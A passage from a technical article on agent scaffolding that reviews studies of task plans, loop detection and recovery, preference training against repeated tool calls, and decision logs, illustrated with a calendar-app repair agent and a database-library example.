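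The score counts only the first occurrence of each phase, so it doesn't detect reversals. The calendar agent could reproduce the bug, try the save fix, test it, undo it, try the display fix, test that and go back again, and still get a perfect score. Running the project's existing tests, which is usually sensible, would lower the score to about 0.93 because the plan doesn't mention them. High compliance with a general workflow is therefore weak evidence that an agent sticks to a particular approach.

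All four models solved fewer problems when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, because they already followed much of the same workflow without it. The drop was larger for the DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, even though they had followed the plan less closely. Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two. GPT-5 mini was, if anything, more compliant in failed runs, because it skipped the reproduction phase on easy bugs and followed the plan more fully on hard ones.

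Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. They deleted either the reproduction phase or the validation phase from the plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug without a plan, but they did so less consistently and solved fewer problems when given a plan that left out reproduction. An incomplete plan can apparently suppress a useful step that the model would otherwise have taken.

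This evidence is stronger for some models than for others. DeepSeek-R1's success rate also fell sharply under the incomplete plans, but in 349 runs where the plan left out the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, which led to repeated errors. It made the same mistake in 413 runs that used the full plan plus a closing summary. Its results therefore reflect its sensitivity to changes in the prompt more than plan quality. DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell only slightly when the plan left out validation, a phase it tended to skip anyway.

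A complete plan can also send an agent into a loop. Each model failed between 11 and 34 problems with the plan that it solved without one, but much of this was random variation, and only 4 to 16 per model remained after Liu and colleagues accounted for it. In the cases they inspected, the plan told the agent to write a test that reproduced the bug, and the agent wrote a faulty one. No correct patch could pass that test, so the agent kept patching and retesting without success. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, though the researchers caution that it may have remembered the published fix from its training data.

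Repeating the full plan every five steps raised the success rates of all four models. The reminders seem to have brought agents back from side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. This result supports showing agents a sound, general workflow more than once.

### Keeping the plan but losing the history

If an agent mostly needs its plan, a scaffold should be able to delete old messages and keep the plan without losing much performance. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. The paper reports 150 runs for each way of handling the history, five on each of 30 tasks.

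| What the agent could see | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Basic instructions and the four latest messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus the original plan | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same as the second row, plus reminders of the plan when a detector called for them | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Success was much lower when the history was deleted, and keeping the plan recovered none of the lost success. The reminders, about six per run, also made little difference.

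Mehta and Datta report that they kept the totals from this experiment but not the results for each task, so they could not calculate proper error margins and give none. They also no longer have the launch settings, the step limit or the exact detector settings, and the shortened versions had contexts of different lengths. The drop of 35 percentage points is too large to put down to chance alone, but the small differences between the three shortened versions mean nothing by themselves.

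The plan's content may explain why keeping it had so little effect. The researchers had asked the model to list the physical actions it would take, such as going to a place and picking up an object. Nobody marked actions as done, and the four latest messages cover only about two actions and their results. An agent with only this information may know it must find a mug but not which cupboards it has already searched. The task list in the calendar example records status and a check for each item, which might have helped, but this experiment did not test such a list. Mehta and Datta recommend keeping the goal, constraints, important results and unfinished subgoals as well as the plan.

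A separate experiment on 30 ALFWorld tasks tested putting the plan text back into the context, either repeatedly or when a detector triggered it. In both cases, the number of tasks solved differed by at most one from the number solved without reminders. Liu and colleagues did find a gain in software repair, but their runs were longer and the repeated text was a tested workflow rather than the model's own guess about the steps ahead.

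Mehta and Datta also measured how much the plan affected the model's internal state. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange in which the model had written its plan, and compared the model's internal numerical representations just before each action. On average, the difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second. By the second action, both histories contained an action that the plan had shaped, so the plan's influence was partly present in each, and the drop does not by itself show that the model was forgetting the plan. With another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time.

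### A commitment store and a hidden plan

The largest reported effect of any commitment device comes from *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026), which tested an agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must discover. The agent's language model proposes goals and experiments, and ordinary code decides which to accept and compiles those into a plan. An external store holds the plan, and the part of the agent that chooses actions consults it at each step. Removing the store raised the measured rate of goal abandonment from 0 to its maximum of 1.

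To score an agent without a store, the scaffold compiled in the background the plan that the full system would have used, but didn't show it to the agent. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. A calendar agent that worked steadily through all five edits of the display fix would therefore score close to 1 if the hidden plan was the save fix. The score measures disagreement with the hidden plan, so it can't show that the agent dropped a goal it had adopted. The full system's score of 0 is unsurprising, since its code feeds the plan to the part that acts.

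The result also comes from only three runs per condition on one game. One of the runs without the store didn't produce enough material for a reference plan, so that condition has two scores. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level. Arjmandi acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the scaffold plays better. So the experiment doesn't show whether following the stored plan was a good idea.

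A fairer test would show both agents the same plan, let both begin to follow it, and then take the stored copy away from one of them. The researcher could then compare each agent's later actions with that plan and check which agent got further in a game that at least some runs complete.

### Why Anthropic and Amp withdrew their lists

Claude Code used to remind the model of its to-do list every five turns, according to *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (2026) by Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the team (reposted by cedrickchee, 2026, as *Claude Code Move 37*). Newer models took the reminders as a sign that they had to stick to the list instead of changing it, and the team replaced the old list tool, TodoWrite, with the Task tools.

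Anthropic later went further and switched both kinds of list tool off by default on newer models. They are also off by default for any model name that Claude Code doesn't recognize, so a builder who connects an unusual model has to turn them on.

The makers of Amp, another coding agent, removed its to-do feature. According to Amp's *TODOs Are Done*, the list had kept earlier models on track, but Claude Opus 4.5 managed without it and worked faster because it no longer spent time and tokens writing the list. Neither company published success rates or costs for these changes, so their accounts are informed observations rather than measurements.

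Shihipar's account and the study by Liu and colleagues reach different conclusions about reminders repeated every five steps or turns. The models differ, but the difference in the repeated text may also explain the disagreement. "Reproduce, patch, validate" remains good advice throughout a repair. A list that includes "switch the text-message reminders to `times.py`" becomes wrong once the agent discovers that the program sends no text messages, and repeating it then pushes the agent toward pointless work. If this explanation is right, a scaffold can safely repeat general rules but should invite the agent to change specific items whenever it repeats them.

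Amp's experience also seems to conflict with the cost savings that Fan and colleagues measured for strong models. Those savings came from models that checked their work for too long without a list. A model that already stops at a sensible point has no excess checking to cut, so writing the list adds cost and brings little benefit. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and a builder can't settle it from a model's general reputation.

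### Testing a list on one's own tasks

The obvious test is to run the same tasks with and without the list. In Claude Code, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1` turns the tools on for models that lack them by default. The difficulty is running enough tasks. Let d be the difference in success rate that the builder wants to detect, and c the share of tasks on which one version succeeds and the other fails. The number of tasks needed is roughly

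n = 7.85 × c / d²

for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the two versions disagree on 15% of tasks, detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes about 120 tasks, five points takes about 470, and two points takes about 2,900. With the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, only differences of about 11 points or more would be likely to show up.

Few teams can run thousands of tasks for one setting, so most can't detect small changes in success rate. Differences in cost and run length as large as those Fan and colleagues found usually show up with fewer tasks, because every task contributes a measurement even when both versions succeed. Each version is also worth running more than once, because Liu and colleagues found significant differences between repeated runs with an identical plan.

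If compression is the reason for having a list, the tasks should be long enough to trigger it. Besides success and cost, the builder should record how many runs end without an edit and how many steps follow the last edit. These counts show whether the agent stops too early or too late, two problems that a list seems to change. None of the ablations counted reversals directly. To check whether a list prevents them, a builder can hash the code after each edit and count how often it returns to an earlier state.

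## Detecting loops and choosing a response

A task list shows which item an agent is working on, but not that the agent has run the same search five times since it started the item. A loop detector can find this repetition, but its builder has to choose a rule for deciding that the agent is in a loop and what the scaffold should do about it. Simple rules detect many loops. Getting the agent to do something better is much harder, at least with the small models used in most of the tests.

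### Detection rules, from exact repeats to lack of progress

The simplest rule flags a tool call with the same name and arguments as an earlier one. The scaffold should first put the arguments in a standard order and remove extra spaces, so that formatting doesn't hide a repeat. Because the rule ignores results, the scaffold can apply it before the call runs. But the rule also wrongly flags repeated calls that would return something new. Chen and colleagues found that these made up about 30% of Qwen3-8B's repeated calls on CodeGym, a set of coding puzzles that an agent solves through tool calls.

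Comparing the results as well as the calls removes those false alarms. The results must match exactly, so a test report that ends with the running time can make every repeat look new. The scaffold should remove such details before comparing. The rule still wrongly flags polling, where an agent repeatedly checks whether a slow job has finished and gets "still running" each time. Tools for waiting need an exemption or a much higher limit.

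An agent can also loop through different actions without taking the same one twice in a row. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a detector for small computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. The detector checks whether the last eight actions, plus the one the agent now proposes, end in a repeated pattern of two to four actions. It misses longer cycles, including the calendar agent's, which is about eight actions long.

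The file hashes suggested earlier for counting reversals can also catch these slower loops during a run. A matching hash flags the calendar agent as soon as it restores the original code, however many steps that took. This rule misses reversals that leave a trivial difference, such as a new comment, and it also flags justified withdrawals. For agents that work through screenshots, *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for diagnosing agent runs, uses an image model to convert each screen to numbers and treats two screens as the same state if their similarity reaches 0.999.

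The broadest rule raises an alarm when some measure of progress, such as the number of passing tests or completed items, hasn't changed for a set number of steps. It can catch an agent that keeps rewording the same useless search, but it can also interrupt one that needs twenty steps to read an unfamiliar program before its first edit. Rewording alone is a poor sign of trouble. In the CodeGym runs with full history, about three-quarters of tasks contained near-duplicate calls, which used the same tool with slightly different arguments or got the same result from different arguments. Chen and colleagues found these calls more often in tasks the agent solved than in tasks it failed.

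### The loop ratio

Counting alarms doesn't show how much of a run the agent wasted. *TIDE* measures this with a loop ratio. A cycle is a series of actions that starts and ends in the same state and contains no smaller cycle, so a single action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A cycle counts toward the ratio only if the agent has just completed an identical one, with the same actions and states:

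loop ratio = actions in immediately repeated cycles / all actions

Suppose the calendar agent is changing a setting through the program's screens, and the Save button doesn't work until it ticks a box.

| Step | Action | Screen afterward | Actions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the settings | new | 0 |
| 2 | Open the time-zone page | new | 0 |
| 3 | Choose Helsinki | new | 0 |
| 4 | Click Save | unchanged | 0 |
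| 5–7 | Click Save three more times | unchanged | 3 |
| 8 | Tick the box | new | 0 |
| 9 | Click Save | new | 0 |
| 10 | Open the day view | new | 0 |

The ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. The click at step 4 doesn't count because no identical cycle came before it, and the one at step 9 doesn't count because it works.

The loop ratio misses some serious loops because it counts only identical cycles that follow one another. When the calendar agent alternates between the save fix and the display fix, it restores the original code with one command each time. Every restoration completes a cycle, but each cycle differs from the one before it, so the loop ratio is zero.

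Among the models in *TIDE*, the loop ratio ranged from zero to 63.3%, which Mistral-7B reached on a small grid puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 stayed at or below 0.2% in all five text environments. Agents that operated screens often looped more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% on one set of desktop tasks and 21.6% on another. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues found at least one exact repeat in 21.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's CodeGym runs, even with the full history. Their loop rate isn't comparable to a loop ratio because it counts runs rather than actions, so a run with one wasted call in thirty counts as much as a run stuck for twenty steps.

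### Setting the threshold

Published detectors differ widely in how much repetition they allow.

| Detector | What it compares | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, for measurement and training | Every earlier call in the run | One earlier call had the same arguments and result |
| OpenHands | The latest actions | The same action returns the same result four times in a row |
| Lee and Choi, repeated action | The previous five actions | At least two match the proposed one, and a model confirms a loop |
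| Lee and Choi, cycle | The previous eight actions | A pattern of two to four actions repeats, and a model confirms a loop |

Lee and Choi deliberately make their rules broad. Two clicks match if they land close together, while typed text and keyboard shortcuts must match exactly. When a rule fires, the scaffold prompts the agent's own model with the screenshot, the recent actions and the proposed action to assess whether the agent is making progress. The prompt omits the rule's evidence so that the model doesn't simply agree with the rule. The original action goes ahead unless the model confirms a loop or recommends a change of strategy.

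They also varied how many occurrences triggered the detector, using the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real desktop. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks without loop recovery. With loop recovery, it completed 33.0% when the detector fired at the second occurrence, 34.8% at the third, 34.9% at the fourth and 35.0% at the fifth. Firing at the second occurrence removed almost all the benefit, probably because the detector interrupted legitimate repetition. Waiting for a fourth or fifth occurrence did not measurably reduce success.

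Three or four identical results are a reasonable starting threshold for most tools. The threshold should be higher for more drastic responses, because a false alarm that ends the run can throw away an hour of work, while one that only adds a sentence to the context does little damage.

### Reminders, refused calls and early stops

When a detector flags a loop, a scaffold can remind the model that it seems stuck, ask it to criticize its own work, block the repeated call or end the run. Chen and colleagues tried all four with Qwen3-8B on 300 CodeGym tasks, summarizing the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens.

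| Response | Runs with a repeated call | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Self-criticism | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Refused call | 46.7% proposed, 5.7% executed | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| End of run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |

Each response had only one run per task, so differences of a few points may be chance. Still, none of the responses clearly helped.

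When the agent repeated a call, the scaffold returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running the call again, and the share of runs that executed a repeat fell to 5.7%. But in 71.3% of tasks the agent still proposed a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the refusals, and it used slightly more tokens. Refusing repeats is therefore a way to protect the outside world from the agent, and makes sense for tools that cost money or send e-mail. The scaffold has to accept or refuse a call before the result is available, so it should allow a repeat if the agent has changed something relevant since the earlier call.

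Ending stuck runs saved about a tenth of the tokens per task, but the success rate also fell, so tokens per solved task rose from about 95,000 to 100,000. These runs were limited to 30 rounds, and the savings could be larger in a scaffold that lets a stuck agent continue for hundreds of steps.

Lee and Choi gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B a "loop breaker", a written warning that described the repetition and suggested another direction. After the warning, the agent repeated exactly the same action in 61.5% of cases, and 92.8% of cases ended in failure. In one case, the agent had already tried several times to turn on a switch, and the advice was simply to turn on the switch. Average success was 37.0% with the loop breaker and 35.3% without it. Lee and Choi suggest that small models lack the reasoning ability to turn advice into a different action. They adapted the loop breaker from a system built on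 large commercial models, which may make better use of it.

A warning could also be more specific. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Plan*, describe a scaffold that gives a hint only when the agent is caught in a trap or takes an invalid action, which avoids the overhead of advice at every step. The hint describes the agent's current state, names the milestone it should be working toward, explains how to complete that milestone and suggests a correction for the next action. For the calendar agent, a hint might be "You have made two of the five edits for the save fix. The failing e-mail test is expected until you change the reminder code. Edit that next, and don't restore the old conversion." The scaffold needs the stored plan to work out that three edits are missing. The full system solved 99.3% of ALFWorld's household tasks with Qwen3-32B, while a system with hints at every step solved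 94.3%. The two systems also differ in their memory and other components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints.

If the agent repeats the same action after two hints, the scaffold should switch to another response. A third hint is unlikely to help and adds text to a context that the model is already using badly.

### Forcing a different action

Once the model confirms a loop, Lee and Choi's scaffold stops the agent from choosing the repeated action again. They noticed that a stuck model could often produce a useful alternative if they sampled it several times. In one example, an agent kept pressing Ctrl+V although the clipboard was empty, while another sample from the same point typed the web address directly.

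1. It samples four possible next actions, with more randomness than usual and a note on what to avoid.
2. It removes malformed actions, duplicates, attempts to declare the task finished and anything that matches the detected loop.
3. If one action remains, the scaffold executes it. If several remain, the model picks one and can't invent another.
4. If none remain, the original action goes ahead.

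With Qwen3-VL-8B, this raised success on OSWorld from 32.8% to 34.8% with a limit of 50 steps and from 33.4% to 35.4% with a limit of 100. Each gain amounts to about seven of the 361 tasks, averaged over five trials. The first gain is nearly three times its standard error and the second about twice, so the effect is probably real but small.

CANDID achieved its larger gains with both loop recovery and a second check, which accepts the agent's claim to be finished only if every sampled action agrees. Together, they raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's success rate from 35.3% to 38.8%. Loop recovery on its own made this model loop less but declare success too early more often. The full system increased running time by 10% and input tokens by 19%.

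The samples were not always different enough to help. In 8.4% of cases all four were identical, and in 83.9% they were all the same type of action, such as four clicks in different places. When the scaffold sampled and selected actions at every step instead of only at risky moments, the success rate fell to 23.5%. Detection therefore matters, since forcing a choice can easily replace a good action with a worse one.

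Neither Lee and Choi nor Chen and colleagues tested handing a stuck task to a person. Doing so is the natural last resort when someone is available, because a person can supply a missing password or point out that the server clock is wrong. When it hands over the task, the scaffold should save the work and report the repeated action, its latest result and the alternatives the agent tried. In an unattended run, the same report makes an early stop more useful.

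### Limits that cover the whole loop

Some loops come from the scaffold's own code. A program may call the model again whenever its answer is invalid, with no limit on the number of retries. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that finds such loops without running the agent. The scanner translates code written for eight agent frameworks into a common description, connects the model calls, tool calls and stored messages in a graph, and looks for cycles that can keep spending money or adding text. It then checks whether each cycle has an effective limit. A language model helps discard harmless cases, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

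The scanner reported 74 problems in 6,549 projects. Reviewers read the code and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The largest groups were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents without a maximum number of turns (14). Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed problem, but the true share could be higher because the scanner can miss loops.

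In one confirmed case, a virtual assistant published by Nvidia handled empty answers from the model by adding a message asking for a real answer and calling the model again. The code didn't limit the number of attempts, so it could loop indefinitely if the model kept returning empty answers. The reminder that stops an agent from finishing with open items on its task list carries the same risk.

Many frameworks have a setting that limits an agent's turns, such as `max_iterations` in LangChain or `max_turns` in OpenAI's Agents SDK, but the limit has to apply to the right loop. If an evaluator keeps rejecting an agent's work and restarting it, a limit of 20 turns per attempt doesn't limit the number of attempts. The builder needs a separate limit on the outer loop, and preferably a budget for the whole task. A scan of the code can find a missing limit, but it can't find an agent that wastes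 all its allowed turns.

### Why a better record was not enough

Listing past actions in an agent's summary did not prevent most loops, even though deleting the record of the latest call raised immediate repeats from 3.3% to 48.8% in the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier. Agents looped in 57.3% of runs with the standard summary, compared with 52.0% when the summary included a trace of executed calls, 54.0% when it included warnings about past actions and 62.7% when it included a ledger of actions already tried.

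The format of the record was not the main problem. Chen and colleagues sampled the next action at 150 points where the agent had looped, using different versions of the record. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line version and 43.3% with no record.

A small chance of repetition at each step adds up over a run, so a record can work well at each decision and still leave many runs with a loop. If an agent repeats a call with probability 3.3% at every step, the chance of at least one repeat in 12 steps is 1 − 0.967¹², or about 33%. With its full history, Qwen3-8B took 12 steps on average and looped in 29.0% of runs. The calculation is rough, because the 3.3% covers only repeats of the latest call. Summaries add another problem. In 32.1% of the compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that the scaffold had already summarized, although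 the instructions were to include executed actions and their results in the summary.

A record can also discourage useful repeats. Where an earlier call had returned different results, so that trying again made sense, the model repeated it in 51.7% of samples when its context included its own history. When the context contained only a note of what the action would return, the rate fell to 20.6%. A note about a past action should therefore record that the agent ran it and when, so that the model can judge whether the result might have changed.

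### Training the model not to repeat

Since a better record and the controls in the scaffold had little effect, Chen and colleagues changed the model itself with a method called DeLoop. It builds training pairs from the agent's own runs. When the agent repeats a call and gets the same result, that call becomes the rejected action, and the first later action that isn't a repeat becomes the preferred one. In the server-counting example from the first section, the rejected action is another search for an unvisited server, and the preferred one marks the server as visited. The method needs no correct answers or human labels, and 82.6% of its 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

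The training uses direct preference optimization, a standard technique for teaching a model to prefer one response to another. For a history x, a preferred action y⁺ and a rejected action y⁻, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

π is the probability the model in training assigns to an action, π₀ is the original model's probability, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its original behavior. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one. In practice, the training made the repeated action far less likely and barely changed the probability of the preferred one.

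| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% | 15.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% | 13.5 | 8.8 |

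All these results are for CodeGym with compression. Shorter runs have fewer chances to repeat an action, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Between the sixth and tenth steps of a run, the share of Qwen3-8B's actions that were repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

Much of the improvement came from giving an answer sooner. When Chen and colleagues put Qwen3-8B back at 250 points where it had looped, the trained model ended the task in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6% before training. It took the recorded way out of the loop about as often as before. With a higher learning rate, the loop rate fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate dropped to 19.3%. Because an agent can avoid loops by stopping after a few steps, anyone who tunes a detector or a model to reduce loops also has to track success.

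The effect on other tasks was mixed. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on additional pairs from other environments cut its loop rate on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions, from 22.4% to 1.2% without losing accuracy. In AppWorld's simulated applications, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but its success rate also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%.

### Loops as cause or symptom

Across the six models that Chen and colleagues compared, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed on average, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because hard tasks take more steps, which leaves more room for both loops and failure. With full history, Qwen3-8B was also more likely to fail tasks in which it repeated a call and got a new result, and this association was stronger than the one for exact loops. If wasted calls were the main reason for failure, repeats that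 returned new results should have the weaker association.

For Qwen3-8B, looping appears to be mostly a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because training removed nearly all of its loops and success hardly changed. On 164 tasks, the trained model answered within four steps on average. It solved 30.1% of those runs in 2.7 steps, and the original model solved the same share in 13.0. The extra ten steps did not raise the original model's success rate because it could either solve a task early on or not at all. Success could also rise without a drop in looping. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens increased the loop rate to 63.3% and success to 29.3%. Training only on pairs from other environments left the loop rate at 55.3% and raised success to 31.3%.

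The results were different for the larger models. Compression had lowered the success rates of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B by about nine percentage points, and the training recovered about seven in each case. Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.6 points. With 300 tasks, any one of these gains might be partly chance, but three in the same direction are fairly convincing. It seems that getting stuck had made these models fail some tasks they could otherwise solve. But the training changed more than the tendency to repeat, so it may have helped in another way.

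CANDID comes closer to a direct test because it changes the agent's action when it loops, without changing the model. Lee and Choi report that, with the 30B model, it replaced at least one looping action in 174 tasks, and the agent then succeeded in 26 of them. Some of those 26 might have succeeded anyway. Most of the other 148 had a problem that a different next action didn't solve.

A loop alarm often means that the agent lacks information or an ability that the task requires. Stopping the repetition limits the waste, but the agent usually also needs something new, such as an untried action, a hint based on the plan, a stronger model or an answer from a person. If the same alarm keeps occurring at the same kind of step, the builder should check that step for a missing tool or an unclear instruction before adjusting the detector.

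## Recording decisions, reasons and failed attempts

A loop detector can flag that the calendar agent has restored its original code, but it doesn't record why the agent chose the save fix, and the task list records only the work and its status. A decision log records the reason and the rejected options, and it can also include the evidence the agent had and what would justify a change. An agent reconsidering an old choice can then check whether anything relevant has changed. Without a log, it has to repeat the whole comparison, and it may reach a different answer if the options were close.

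### Architecture decision records

Software teams had this problem long before agents did. Michael Nygard's article *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) describes a developer who joins a project and is baffled by a past decision. Without knowing the reason for it, the developer can only accept or change it blindly. Accepting it may preserve a choice that no longer makes sense, and changing it may break a requirement that nobody has tested yet. An agent is in much the same position each time its context is compressed.

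Nygard's remedy is the architecture decision record, a text file of one or two pages about a single decision. The team keeps it in the same repository as the code. Each record has a title and describes the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including the bad ones. If the team reverses the decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends recording the serious alternatives to a decision with their pros and cons, a confidence level, and any changes that should lead the team to reconsider. It advises teams never to edit an accepted record. A team that changes its mind writes a new record and links the old one to it, which shows how long each decision was in force.

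Nygard had little evidence that the format works. His teams had used it for about three months, and the six to ten developers who had rotated through those projects all said they appreciated the context.

### Execution plans and session logs

OpenAI's execution plan, or ExecPlan, is a long plan that an agent updates as it works, and it includes a decision log. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) uses one to convert part of an old investment system written in COBOL. The developer prompts Codex to add notable findings to the log after surveying the old code, and to update the log after each meaningful chunk of work.

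*Plans.md file mentioned in the Shipping with Codex talk at Dev Day* contains a forum user's reconstruction of the template from screenshots of an OpenAI talk. Each log entry has a decision, a rationale, a date and an author. A separate section records surprises, each with its evidence. The plan has to be complete enough for an agent with no memory of the earlier work to continue from it. The template has no field for rejected options or for what would justify changing a decision. An agent can put both in the rationale, but a scaffold can't easily check whether the agent did.

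The template also requires the agent to record every decision, which is probably too many. Nygard recorded only decisions that affect things like a program's structure, dependencies and interfaces. A reasonable rule for an agent is to log a choice if undoing it would take more than a few steps, or if the agent seriously considered another option.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that had Codex write all the code for a large product, about a million lines in five months. The team used short, temporary plans for small changes and execution plans with decision logs for complex work. It saved the execution plans in the repository, with separate folders for active and completed ones. Lopopolo doesn't compare this with work done without logs, so the project shows that the practice is workable but not how much it helped.

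*Written by AI, Managed by AI* (2026) reports on a project that ran for 391 consecutive sessions. One file described the current state, and in each session the agent added a log of how it had reached its decisions and why it had rejected the alternatives. The agent started each new session by reading only the current-state file, so the amount it had to read stayed about the same however long the project had been running. It read an old log only when it needed to revisit a decision. The paper is a case report with no comparison group.

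### A log entry for a database library

Suppose the calendar program keeps its appointments in text files and the agent has to move them to a database. It considers three Python libraries. The first, `sqlite3`, comes with Python and works with SQLite, which stores a whole database in one file. SQLAlchemy and Peewee are add-ons that work with several kinds of database and can generate many of the queries. The agent decides at step 30 and writes this entry before it edits any code:

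```
id:          D-4
decision:    Use sqlite3 to store appointments.
status:      accepted
made:        step 30, by the agent, code version 8f2c1e
reason:      One server needs one small database, and sqlite3
             adds nothing to install.
rejected:    SQLAlchemy - easier to change databases later, but
             adds a dependency and more setup.
             Peewee - less setup, but still a dependency.
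facts:       deploy.yaml starts one server (read at step 22).
             Saving 10,000 test appointments took 1.4 seconds
             (test run at step 28).
assumptions: The program will stay on one server. Nobody has
             confirmed this.
cost:        About a dozen queries to write by hand.
confidence:  medium
reopen_if:   The program has to run on more than one server,
             the user asks for another database, or
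             the storage tests show lost or refused writes.
affects:     storage.py, requirements.txt
```

Every fact has a source the agent can recheck. The assumption is separate because `deploy.yaml` shows only how the program runs today. The last field sets when the scaffold shows the entry, such as when the agent tries to add a library to `requirements.txt`.

### The same doubt fifty steps later

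By step 80, the scaffold has compressed the history and the agent is writing its ninth query by hand. The agent proposes installing SQLAlchemy to make this easier, and the scaffold responds with entry D-4.

In the first version of the story, nothing has changed. The entry already lists handwritten queries as a drawback the agent accepted. `deploy.yaml` still starts one server, the storage tests pass, and the user hasn't asked for another database, so the agent keeps `sqlite3` and finishes the query. Checking took one or two steps, whereas switching would have meant rewriting eight working queries.

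In the second version, the agent opens `deploy.yaml` and finds that the user has added a second server. With the current `sqlite3` setup, each server would have its own file, so people would see different appointments depending on which server answered them. This contradicts the recorded assumption and meets the first condition for reopening. Meeting a condition only reopens the question, so the agent asks the user, who confirms that both servers need the same appointments.

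The agent then writes D-9, which chooses SQLAlchemy with PostgreSQL, a database that both servers can share. D-9 cites the changed file and the user's answer. The scaffold marks D-4 as superseded by D-9, leaves the rest of D-4 unchanged, and adds the eight queries to the task list. D-4 remains useful because a later agent may find SQLAlchemy cumbersome and wonder why the program doesn't use `sqlite3`.

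In both versions the model has to act on the entry, and in the DeLoop experiments a ledger of tried actions did not stop loops. A scaffold can help by refusing a change to a file listed under `affects` until the agent names the condition the change meets.

### Keeping the log and showing it to the model

Appending to a record is safer than overwriting it, because overwriting permanently destroys observations. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a record that software only adds to and a shorter working store derived from it. If the working store has the wrong format, the builder can rebuild it from the record. For a decision log, the working store can be a list of the decisions still in force.

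That shorter list is also what the model should normally see. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) gave models either a growing log of events or only the current state worked out from that log. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one model's ranking accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.53 as the log grew. Given only the current state, it stayed between 0.95 and 0.99. When the model saw both, its accuracy dropped back toward its scores with the log alone. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.95 with a log of 256 events, 0.04 below its score with the state, and the state was clearly better only at about 1,024 events. Few decision logs get that long, so a strong model could probably work from the full log. But superseded entries look a lot like current ones, and there is little reason to show them until the agent reconsiders the decision.

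When the scaffold reminds the agent of something, the reminder should come from a stored entry. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a second model that watches an agent and decides when to remind it of earlier facts. When the second model had no stored memory to draw on, its reminders helped in some areas, but the agent did worse on airline tasks than it did with no reminders.

Facts and guesses need separate fields, and it helps to record where each came from. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for research projects that preserves decisions and dead ends. At the end of each conversation between a researcher and an agent, a tool extracts these events and labels each one as the researcher's own, suggested by the AI, carried out by the AI, or revised by the researcher. An AI suggestion keeps that label until the researcher confirms it. Findings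 that are still unclear stay in a separate folder until there is more evidence.

Checking entries before saving them also helps. When *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) removed the step that checks an agent's summaries before they enter its memory, wrong or incomplete summaries were saved and the agent based later decisions on them. A scaffold could at least confirm that the files and test runs cited in an entry exist.

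As with the task list, only one agent should write to the log, and its helpers should send it proposals. The agent needs tools to add entries and change their status, but not to delete them. If the user chose the database library, the agent shouldn't be able to supersede that choice without the user's approval. It can add a new entry with the status "proposed" and ask the user.

### How long a failed attempt stays useful

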